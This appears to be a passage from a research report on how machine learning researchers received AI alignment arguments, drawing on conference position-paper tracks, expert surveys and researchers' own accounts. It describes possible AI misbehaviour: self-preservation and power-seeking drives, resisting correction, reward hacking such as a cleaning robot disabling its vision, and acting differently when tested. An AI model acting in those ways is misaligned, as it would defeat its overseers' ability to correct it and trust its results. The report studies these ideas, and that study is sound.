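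The chairs for 2026 were Alex Lu, David Rügamer and the philosopher Seth Lazar. In *Soliciting self-nominations for area chairs for the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track*, Lu, Rügamer and Lazar (2026) generally expected area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, to have at least two years' experience of reviewing for a major machine learning conference or a related one. As a rule of thumb, they also wanted candidates to have been the last author on three to five papers. In machine learning the last author is usually the senior researcher, but philosophers mostly write alone. Some philosophers would qualify, particularly those who work on AI ethics, but many who could judge a paper on instrumental convergence would not.

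The track also began sharing reviewers with the rest of the conference, because authors had complained of a bias against technical topics in 2025. This could make it harder to find a suitable reviewer for a philosophical paper. NeurIPS tried to limit the problem by letting authors state which disciplines their paper draws on.

The 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS received 969 submissions, many of them substantially AI-written, which its rules did not allow. NeurIPS (2026) used a detection program that flagged every passage as AI-generated in 28% of the submissions, compared with 2% of a sample from the evaluations and datasets track. The chairs rejected 178 papers and asked for evidence that people had done the substantial work on another 123. An essay is easy to generate because it needs no data or working code. If reviewers come to expect AI-written position papers, they may read honest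 conceptual papers with more suspicion.

NeurIPS was due to announce its 2026 decisions on 24 September, but the front page of the conference blog lists no post with acceptance figures for position papers. The 2025 papers are therefore the better guide to what the tracks publish.

### What the tracks publish

Yang and colleagues studied 191 papers from the 2025 tracks at both conferences. About 75% proposed changes to an existing practice, such as a benchmark or a way of evaluating models, while 17% argued that the field should take a new direction. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers find the first kind easier to judge, because they can check whether a benchmark is flawed but can only guess whether a new direction will be important.

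The ratings don't clearly support this explanation, because papers that proposed new directions averaged 6.29 on a ten-point scale and papers that proposed changes to existing practice averaged 6.24. Authors may simply write more of the second kind, perhaps because they expect reviewers to prefer it.

The 24 papers with no measurement study, dataset, proposed experiment or critique of a benchmark had an average rating of 6.51, slightly higher than the 6.40 for papers with measurement studies, and 12 of the 24 were successful. This is the most encouraging result for conceptual work, because we would expect lower scores if reviewers in these tracks strongly disliked pure argument.

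But the sample contains all 40 papers that NeurIPS accepted and only 55 of the roughly 456 that it rejected after review, because rejected papers are not public if their authors withdrew them. The withdrawn papers might well have had worse scores. The classification of papers by type of evidence was also one of the less reliable parts of the study. Two AI models agreed on the type for 60% of the papers.

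Very little of this work is about alignment. The two conferences accepted 113 of the papers in the sample, and going by their titles, four are mainly about aligning AI or keeping control of it:

- *Humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (ICML)
- *Challenges and future directions of data-centric AI alignment*, by Min-Hsuan Yeh and colleagues (ICML)
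- *AI testing should account for sophisticated strategic behaviour*, by Vojtech Kovarik and colleagues (NeurIPS)
- *Towards bidirectional human-AI alignment*, by Hua Shen and colleagues (NeurIPS)

This is about 3.5%. A looser definition that included papers on democratic control of AI, political neutrality and AI safety in general would bring the number to around ten. The papers by Kulveit and Kovarik are the closest to the arguments in this report. Kovarik and colleagues discuss how a system might behave differently because it knows people are testing it, a problem Bostrom had discussed in *Superintelligence*.

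NeurIPS also rejected some relevant papers in 2025, including *Mechanistic interpretability needs philosophy* and *Goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder*. The second is about whether it makes sense to say that an AI has a goal, which matters a great deal for Bostrom's argument. We don't know how many conceptual alignment papers people submitted, so we can't tell whether there were few acceptances because reviewers rejected the papers or because authors sent them elsewhere.

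### The requirement to say what should be done

Both conferences define a position paper as one that argues for a view about what should be done. This definition suits Gabriel's paper, which concludes that theorists should look for principles people can accept as fair. It fits less well when a paper tries to establish what is true, as with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and Gallow's reply to instrumental convergence, neither of which is a recommendation.

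Authors can often get around this by adding a recommendation. Bostrom could have called his paper "AI developers should not assume that intelligent systems will have good goals" and changed little else. One of ICML's *2026 position papers* similarly presents ordinary conceptual analysis as advice. It recommends that researchers distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" they measure in experiments, and that they state the non-technical commitments behind their idea of alignment.

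The conferences also seem to apply the rule loosely. ICML accepted *Probabilistic modelling is sufficient for causal inference*, which NeurIPS now recommends as an example of a position paper because it takes a conceptual stance. Yang and colleagues classified 11 papers as describing the field without clearly saying what ought to happen, and five of them were successful. So the rule is not the main obstacle, though it probably puts off some authors.

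ICML's other requirements could be harder to meet. Its 2026 call requires a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable", and reviewers consider whether the paper explains what steps people should take and who should take them. An author who thinks that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence might have no steps to offer. The objection about future systems also applies here, since falsifiability is a formal condition. NeurIPS does not use the word "falsifiable", but it requires claims about machine learning systems to have a basis in technical research.

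The tracks do little to make room for longer papers or replies. NeurIPS still allows only nine pages. It encourages authors to discuss opposing views, but it has no regular place for critics to publish replies, such as Häggström's to Müller and Cannon. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in one of the accepted NeurIPS papers that machine learning conferences should create a track for refutations and critiques. NeurIPS has a track for presenting journal papers at the conference, but the examples it gives are machine learning and statistics journals.

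The tracks have therefore removed the most obvious barrier, which was that these conferences had almost no place for papers without results. But they suit short arguments about current practice much better than long arguments about what a future system would be like. They also came too late to help the best-known texts. When ICML opened its track, Gabriel's paper was four years old and Bostrom's was twelve, and any machine learning researchers who knew those arguments had come across them elsewhere.

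## What surveys show about machine learning researchers' opinion of the arguments

Since 2016, several groups have surveyed machine learning researchers about these arguments. Their results are evidence of whether researchers have heard of an argument and whether they accept it, which are the first two senses of credibility. None of the groups checked whether researchers later built on an argument in their work.

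### Who has heard of the arguments

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Of the researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% of AI alignment. Some of the 76% may have been thinking of something else, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. The researchers were split on the two core arguments Gates presented: that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

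Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured familiarity in more detail. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew four terms from the alignment literature:

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
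| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that are more capable than people) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having an AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The share who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well was 21%, which Field's abstract mistakenly gives as the share who "had heard of" it. We can't tell how many had never heard of it, since the 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

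Bostrom discusses both instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition in *Superintelligence*, so probably few of these researchers had read the book closely. But they could have come across the ideas without the names. About 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Even if everyone who knew the term "instrumental convergence" agreed, 14% of the sample must have agreed without really knowing it. Researchers are also unfamiliar with many terms from their own field. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data.

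Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come from not knowing the literature. But the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers, and it could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Around 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. They know the terms and are worried, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation.

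### Russell's argument in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The best evidence on whether researchers accept one of the arguments comes from three surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Each survey showed conference authors the same summary of Russell's argument, taken from a short essay he published on the website Edge in 2014, five years before *Human Compatible*. Besides his warning about badly specified objectives, the summary includes the claim that any sufficiently capable machine will want to keep existing and acquire resources in order to do its task.

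Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and 352 authors from NeurIPS and ICML answered it (21% of those contacted). AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and 738 responded (17%). For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it also invited authors from four other publication venues, and 2,778 people responded (15%). Each person saw only some of the questions.

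The 2016 survey used the same answer scale as the later ones, which a comparison across years requires. Grace and colleagues' table of results lists the second-highest answer as "an important problem" for 2016 and "a very important problem" for later years, but the 2016 label is shortened. The full wording in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also includes "very important".

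The first question was whether the argument points at an important problem:

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

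The share choosing one of the top two answers rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, and was 54% in 2023. AI Impacts gives the number of people who answered this question only for 2023 (1,322). But even if just 100 people answered it in each of the earlier years, a 19-point increase would be unlikely to happen by chance.

The increase came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost four months after the 2022 survey closed. *Human Compatible* came out between the first two surveys, but so did far more capable language models, and the surveys can't separate the book's effect from that of the models.

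The fall from 21% to 13% in the top answer is harder to interpret. The wider range of venues could have caused it, although Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the rest of the 2023 sample on the questions they checked.

AI Impacts also asked how valuable it is to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI:

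| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |

This is the closest any of the surveys comes to the third sense of credibility. Russell's problem has become much more popular by this measure, but in 2023 69% still thought that working on it was no more valuable than working on other problems. Someone can consistently hold this view and think the problem is very important, for instance if they expect little progress until AI is more advanced. The answers on difficulty fit this explanation:

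| How hard the problem is, compared with others in AI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that the results should be out soon. The 2023 answers about Russell's argument appear to be the latest available.

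### What a "yes" to Russell means

The wording probably makes agreement look stronger than it is. Three of the five answers to the first question begin with "yes", so a lukewarm respondent who picks the middle option counts as agreeing. Respondents read Russell's case but no objections to it. They also saw his name at the start, so some may have deferred to a famous AI researcher.

The summary also combines several claims, so people might say "yes" because they know from experience that machines exploit badly specified objectives, while rejecting the claim that machines will try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Another question in the 2023 survey suggests that many respondents do reject the second claim. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Respondents rated taking actions to attain power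 as the least likely, and it was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. Field's respondents were also divided about whether people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, with 35% agreeing that they can.

Researchers can also accept that a problem is important without expecting a catastrophe. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This matches Carlsmith's original estimate, but respondents wouldn't necessarily accept his premises. AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely people were to cause such an outcome by failing to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so these numbers are rough guesses at best.

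About 55% of researchers asked in 2023 attributed concerns about future risks from AI to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely. About the same share called Russell's problem very important or among the most important. Researchers may take a worry more seriously when it comes from someone who understands the technology.

AI Impacts also asked researchers about an argument closer to *Superintelligence*, that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The share who considered this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. Researchers became much more likely to see Russell's problem as important, but hardly more likely to expect an intelligence explosion.

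### Who answers these surveys

The response rate was 15%, so the results could be badly wrong if worried researchers were much more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace argues that this is unlikely. The 2023 invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the same as in the whole sample, but 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot.

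These are good reasons to trust the median probability of extinction, but Grace doesn't report the same check for the questions about Russell's argument. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely as average to respond, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, so the sample somewhat underrepresents people at companies and senior researchers, whose opinions strongly influence what the field works on.

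The surveys also have links to the circle of people who developed the arguments. Open Philanthropy helped fund the 2016 survey and funded the 2023 one. Bostrom's institute at Oxford also supported the 2016 survey, whose authors thank Bostrom for inspiring it. These links may have influenced the choice of questions, though they give no reason to think that respondents answered dishonestly.

### The worries researchers name first

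O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London instead let people name their own worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* analysed 4,260 responses from AI preprint authors. The survey ran in June and July 2024, about twenty months before publication.

One survey received 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3% of answers named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. These last two categories are hard to separate, because someone who worries about losing control of AI may have extinction in mind. An answer could also belong to more than one category, so the two together cover at most about 7% of the answers.

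The London survey is good evidence that few researchers put existential risk first, but it is not evidence about how many accept the arguments for it. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from it that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, but the question is too narrow to support this. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but is almost certain that it will flood the internet with misinformation, might reasonably name misinformation as their main worry while accepting every premise of Russell's argument. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a majority also considered Russell's problem at least very important.

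The two groups have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as forecasters, which hides how uncertain and varied their views are. This objection is fair for the extinction questions, where small changes in wording can matter, but less so for the questions about Russell's argument, which don't ask for a forecast. An open question does have the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents.

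Grace replies that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were in the final analysis. AI Impacts' rate of 15% counts people who answered at least one question, and about 14% reached the end, so its response rate was much higher whether one counts people who started or people who finished.

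### Which texts researchers prefer

Two small studies had researchers read something and then tested their reactions. In the first, Gates and Collin Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The authors rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. From most to least preferred, the overall order was:

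1. Jacob Steinhardt, the opening posts of *More Is Different for AI*
2. Vael Gates, a talk on what researchers think about AI
3. Sam Bowman, an essay on why language researchers should engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman, a post on common arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell, the Edge essay that AI Impacts also used
6. Paul Christiano, a talk on current work in alignment
7. Ajeya Cotra, an essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
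8. Joseph Carlsmith, the first 37 minutes of a talk on power-seeking AI

In their comments, readers said they disliked philosophical approaches and speculation, and wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. Some also disliked the focus on existential risk. Researchers may reject arguments because they sound like philosophy, and Carlsmith's last place fits that explanation.

But the study can't show this, because the texts differ in many other ways. Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher and Carlsmith is a philosopher, so readers may have reacted to the author's status. Status can't be the whole explanation, though, because Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, came sixth, while Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second. Gates also ran the study, which may have made people kinder to that talk.

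The texts also make different claims. One commenter on the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts spend little time on the risks of AI. Their main claim, that larger systems can behave in qualitatively new ways, is much easier to accept than the claim that AI might permanently disempower humanity. The ranking may therefore show that researchers prefer less alarming conclusions, regardless of style. Readers who said they disliked philosophy gave the highest ratings to Steinhardt's posts, which defend the use of thought experiments and argue for taking philosophy more seriously.

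With only 28 readers, small differences in the ranking could easily be due to chance. Gates and Burns also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. How much a researcher liked Steinhardt's posts or Carlsmith's talk may not reflect how much the material influenced their thinking.

Field did test whether reading a text changed respondents' opinions. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts were Russell's Edge essay; a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future; and a *WIRED* news article that did not discuss existential risk.

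Readers found Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing of the four. But opinions moved only slightly towards concern, and Field found no statistically significant effect from any of the texts. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also measured opinions minutes after people read a short excerpt, whereas a book takes several hours to read and may change a reader's mind gradually.

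Field's result still counts against the suggestion that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. If researchers were sceptical mainly because nobody had explained the argument to them, a clear explanation from a famous colleague should have had a noticeable effect. Perhaps researchers need more than one explanation, or perhaps most had already heard enough to form an opinion.

### The missing experiment on outlets

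None of these studies tested whether publication in a philosophy journal or an academic book makes an argument more credible. No participants read a passage from *Minds and Machines*, *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible* as part of the studies. The Russell text was an online essay in all three AI Impacts surveys and in both reading studies, and the Carlsmith text was a talk. Comparing Bostrom's journal article with Steinhardt's posts would not settle the question either, because the two differ in author, content and style as well as outlet.

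A better experiment would show everyone the same passage and change only the label. One group could be told it came from a philosophy journal, another from a NeurIPS paper, and a third from a blog. The author's name would be left out or kept the same for everyone. Researchers would say whether they found the argument convincing and whether they would consider working on the problem. If 50% of one group and 60% of another found it convincing, reliably detecting the difference would take about 390 people in each group. The 1,322 people who answered AI Impacts' first question about Russell in 2023 would have been enough for three groups.

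AI Impacts already gives different wordings of some questions to random groups, so it could run a simple version by removing Russell's name for half of its respondents. This would show how much of the agreement depends on who is making the argument. A test of outlets would need the additional labels, and it would measure only how researchers react to an argument they are given to read. It couldn't measure how an outlet affects whether researchers come across the argument at all, which might matter more.

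## Whether books, colleagues or experiments changed researchers' minds

Nobody has tested whether publication in a journal or book makes an alignment argument more credible, so the remaining evidence is what researchers said publicly about the arguments, what they cited, and how they explain their own changes of mind.

### The complaint about peer review

Few named, dated examples support the common story that machine learning researchers dismissed alignment arguments between about 2016 and 2022 because the arguments had not appeared in peer-reviewed venues. The best-documented sceptics of the time had other complaints. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asks for evidence, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford calls AI "eons away". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) objected that talk of extreme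 scenarios can become too speculative and imprecise.

Grace (2017) categorized 74 written answers from researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey about what people who worry about AI misunderstand. She thought several categories expressed the same view, that current systems can do only narrow, well-specified tasks, so general AI is extremely far away. A philosophy referee might have helped make the arguments for concern more precise, but could not have supplied the missing evidence or shown that general AI was close.

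Bostrom told The New Yorker that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away because they did not want people to confuse them with "flaky, crackpot type of things". Publishing with a university press presumably helped the subject's reputation.

Referees for *Minds and Machines* reviewed both Bostrom's 2012 paper and Gabriel's 2020 one, so the complaint about a lack of peer review, taken literally, is wrong about the best-known papers. It is closer to the truth if it means review by machine learning researchers, though there are exceptions, such as the first paper on assistance games, which NeurIPS accepted in 2016.

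Researchers also probably did not care much whether a paper had been refereed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* circulated as a preprint, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) still cited it as one four years later. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) nevertheless called it a "landmark paper" and used its list of problems to describe the field. But *Concrete Problems* had authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, which may have reassured readers as much as refereeing would have.

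### The dispute over *Superintelligence*

Leading AI researchers had considered the subject before Bostrom's book came out. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, ran a panel on the long-term future of AI. Bart Selman, who helped organise the panel, told The New Yorker that the mood was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

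At the start of 2015, a few months after *Superintelligence* appeared, the physicist Max Tegmark brought Bostrom and AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. The meeting led to an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit where Tegmark worked. More than 8,000 people signed it, including the leading deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. *AI Magazine*, which the AAAI publishes, printed it as a letter to the editor.

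The letter is weak evidence that the signatories accepted Bostrom's argument. It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and says AI systems must do what people want, but it doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. Etzioni and LeCun also signed it, although LeCun, according to Field, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero.

It is also unclear whether the book made researchers more willing to listen. Deep learning had produced startling advances between the AAAI panel and the Puerto Rico meeting. In the institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) said the research was timely because of rapid progress.

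Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the most famous objection in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng was still making the comparison a year later.

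Ng's remark is mainly about priorities. Someone could accept every premise in *Superintelligence* and still agree with him that there was nothing useful to do in 2015. As a reply to Bostrom, though, the remark is weak in two ways. Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to become evil or conscious, only to pursue the wrong goal very competently. Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars also assumes that people could deal with the problem once it arrived. Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, but Bostrom and Russell think a sufficiently capable machine might prevent anyone from correcting it.

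Etzioni's early objection addressed the argument more directly. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a blog post, criticizes Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates for raising the alarm without being AI researchers, then quotes Etzioni, an AI researcher. He thought the dystopian view confused intelligence with autonomy. A system can be excellent at answering questions without ever acting by itself. The distinction is reasonable, but it is less reassuring now that companies build AI agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

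In 2016 Etzioni asked the AAAI's fellows, a group of distinguished researchers, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 responses, a response rate of 41%:

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

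Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that definition, 74 of the 80 respondents did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts do not think superintelligence threatens humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's poll had asked only about timing, not about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so the poll counted one of the best-known worriers as unworried. They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being close. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore any catastrophic risk from climate change that is more than 25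 years away.

Dafoe and Russell were clearly right about what the poll could show, but they were less careful with their own figures. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity. That 15% combines "on balance bad" with "extremely bad", so a researcher who expected mass unemployment but no danger of extinction could have been in that majority.

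Etzioni responded in November 2016, apologising for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still thought that scientists should use data to assess claims about risk. The dispute shows that leading researchers knew about Bostrom's book by 2016. However, they argued mostly about dates, surveys and the standing of the people speaking, and hardly anyone argued about whether intelligence guarantees good goals.

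### What *Concrete Problems* took from the book

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites *Superintelligence* as an example of public discussion that highlights extreme scenarios, but Amodei and colleagues write that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They cite Davis's review and another by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, for the complaint about speculation. Later they place Bostrom's book in the work of a "Futurist Community" and contrast that work with their own empirical study of modern systems.

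"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems, two of which come from giving a machine the wrong objective, which is also the central problem in Russell's argument. In an example of the first, a robot rewarded for moving a box knocks over a vase in its way. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody could list everything else the robot might damage. The second is reward hacking, where a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision.

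Amodei and colleagues turn these worries into ideas that researchers can test. One is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. But if the penalty depends on how much the world differs from its starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing things too. A better version compares the results of the robot's plan with what would happen if it did nothing. This can also fail, because a robot carrying a heavy box can do a lot of damage by suddenly doing nothing.

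Another suggestion is to penalise influence, which is close to Bostrom's worry about machines that acquire power. The standard measure, called empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to the future state of the world. Suppose a robot can press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes. It can press the button or not, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit. If the robot instead makes ten harmless yes-or-no choices and someone writes them down, there are 2<sup>10</sup> possible records and its empowerment is 10 bits. The harmless robot therefore gets a much higher score. Amodei and colleagues recognised this flaw and proposed looking for better measures, which is much easier for an engineer to agree to than thinking about superintelligence.

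It is hard to say how much of this they owed to Bostrom. They cite *Superintelligence* but not his 2012 paper in *Minds and Machines*. The only writings they credit with inspiring parts of their paper are informal posts by two of its authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. Bostrom's circle also contributed conversation and money. They thank Toby Ord and Daniel Dewey, who worked at his institute, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute partly supported Christiano.

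Other researchers then built on *Concrete Problems*. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of toy environments, includes one in which an agent has to reach its destination without making an irreversible change. Inverse reward design treats the reward a designer wrote down as incomplete evidence of what the designer wanted, which is similar to Russell's proposal. Researchers could work on either without an opinion on human extinction.

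### The textbook

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Russell and Peter Norvig published in 2020, introduces the value alignment problem in its first chapter. It describes the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, as inadequate in the long run. Later chapters cover the off-switch game and assistance games.

This has probably made the argument familiar to many students who would never read a philosophy journal. But it is poor evidence that the field had accepted the argument, because Russell was putting his own research into his own textbook. *Superintelligence* also can't be the only reason the textbook covers the subject, since the previous edition, from 2009, had already discussed the risks of advanced AI and cited both Omohundro and Yudkowsky.

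### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds

Bengio and Hinton both signed the 2015 letter, but neither became seriously worried about human extinction until 2023. They have each explained why.

Bengio read *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that the book made him more aware of the risk and that he understood the argument intellectually, but still believed that AI research was on a good path and that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures at first, but grew more and more impressed within a month or two. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable.

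He gives the book slightly more credit in an interview, Lovely's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Some years earlier he would have said that people would just build machines to do what they want. Russell's book made him see that this was not so easy, and when his timeline changed it was like "one plus one equals two". His reasoning had two premises:

1. Nobody knows how to make an AI that is smarter than people and safe.
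2. Such an AI may exist within a few years.

Russell helped convince him of the first premise, and ChatGPT helped convince him of the second. Before 2023, he could accept Russell's argument and carry on as usual because he rejected the second premise. If he hadn't accepted the first, he might have been just as impressed by ChatGPT and simply looked forward to what came next.

Bengio's former student David Krueger had been very concerned about the subject for about a decade, but Bengio says he didn't pay much attention. He admits that, like many people, he did not want to look in uncomfortable places.

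Geoffrey Hinton attributes his change of mind to a language model's abilities and his own technical work, and books have no obvious role in his account. He told The Spectator, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". One shock was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he says he was trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts when he became convinced that digital computation was better than what the brain does, partly because identical digital copies can share everything they learn.

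Around March 2023, Hinton started talking to other people who were scared, including the researcher Roger Grosse, and they encouraged him to go public. Hinton says he was already worried, so these colleagues seem to have affected his decision to speak out more than they affected his opinion.

Hinton has nevertheless come to use one of Bostrom's main arguments. Brown quotes him in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* as calling control "a very good subgoal" for an AI, since it would help with whatever else the AI was trying to do. Bostrom made almost exactly this argument, called instrumental convergence, in 2012. Hinton may have learned it from Bostrom, from a colleague or from a conversation about someone else's book, or he may have thought of it himself.

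People often misremember why they changed their minds, and these are only two researchers, whose stories are well known because they changed theirs. Others saw the same progress and kept their views. In October 2023, Ng still thought that people were vastly exaggerating the danger, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023). LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, also remained a sceptic. Progress in AI can make a researcher expect powerful systems sooner, but it cannot show that those systems will have bad goals.

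### The standing of the people speaking

In May 2023 Bengio and Hinton were the leading signatories of a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of several AI companies also signed it. Critics could no longer say, as they had in 2015, that the people raising the alarm did not work on AI.

This must have made the worry more respectable, but its effect on researchers' beliefs is less clear. Russell was already a famous AI researcher in 2015, but his support for Bostrom did not persuade Ng or Etzioni. Signing a letter also commits a researcher to less than it may seem. Thomas Dietterich signed the 2015 letter while he was president of the AAAI. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he later objected to AI Impacts' questions about extinction because he thinks they promote the idea that AI is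 an existential threat.

Bengio laughed as he told Lovely that the share of machine learning researchers who pay attention to existential risk had risen from about 0.1% to perhaps 5%. Those figures are far too low if they are meant to count everyone who takes Russell's argument seriously. More than half of AI Impacts' respondents already considered Russell's problem at least very important in 2022, before Bengio and Hinton spoke out, so they cannot have caused the rise since 2016.

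### Experiments on trained models

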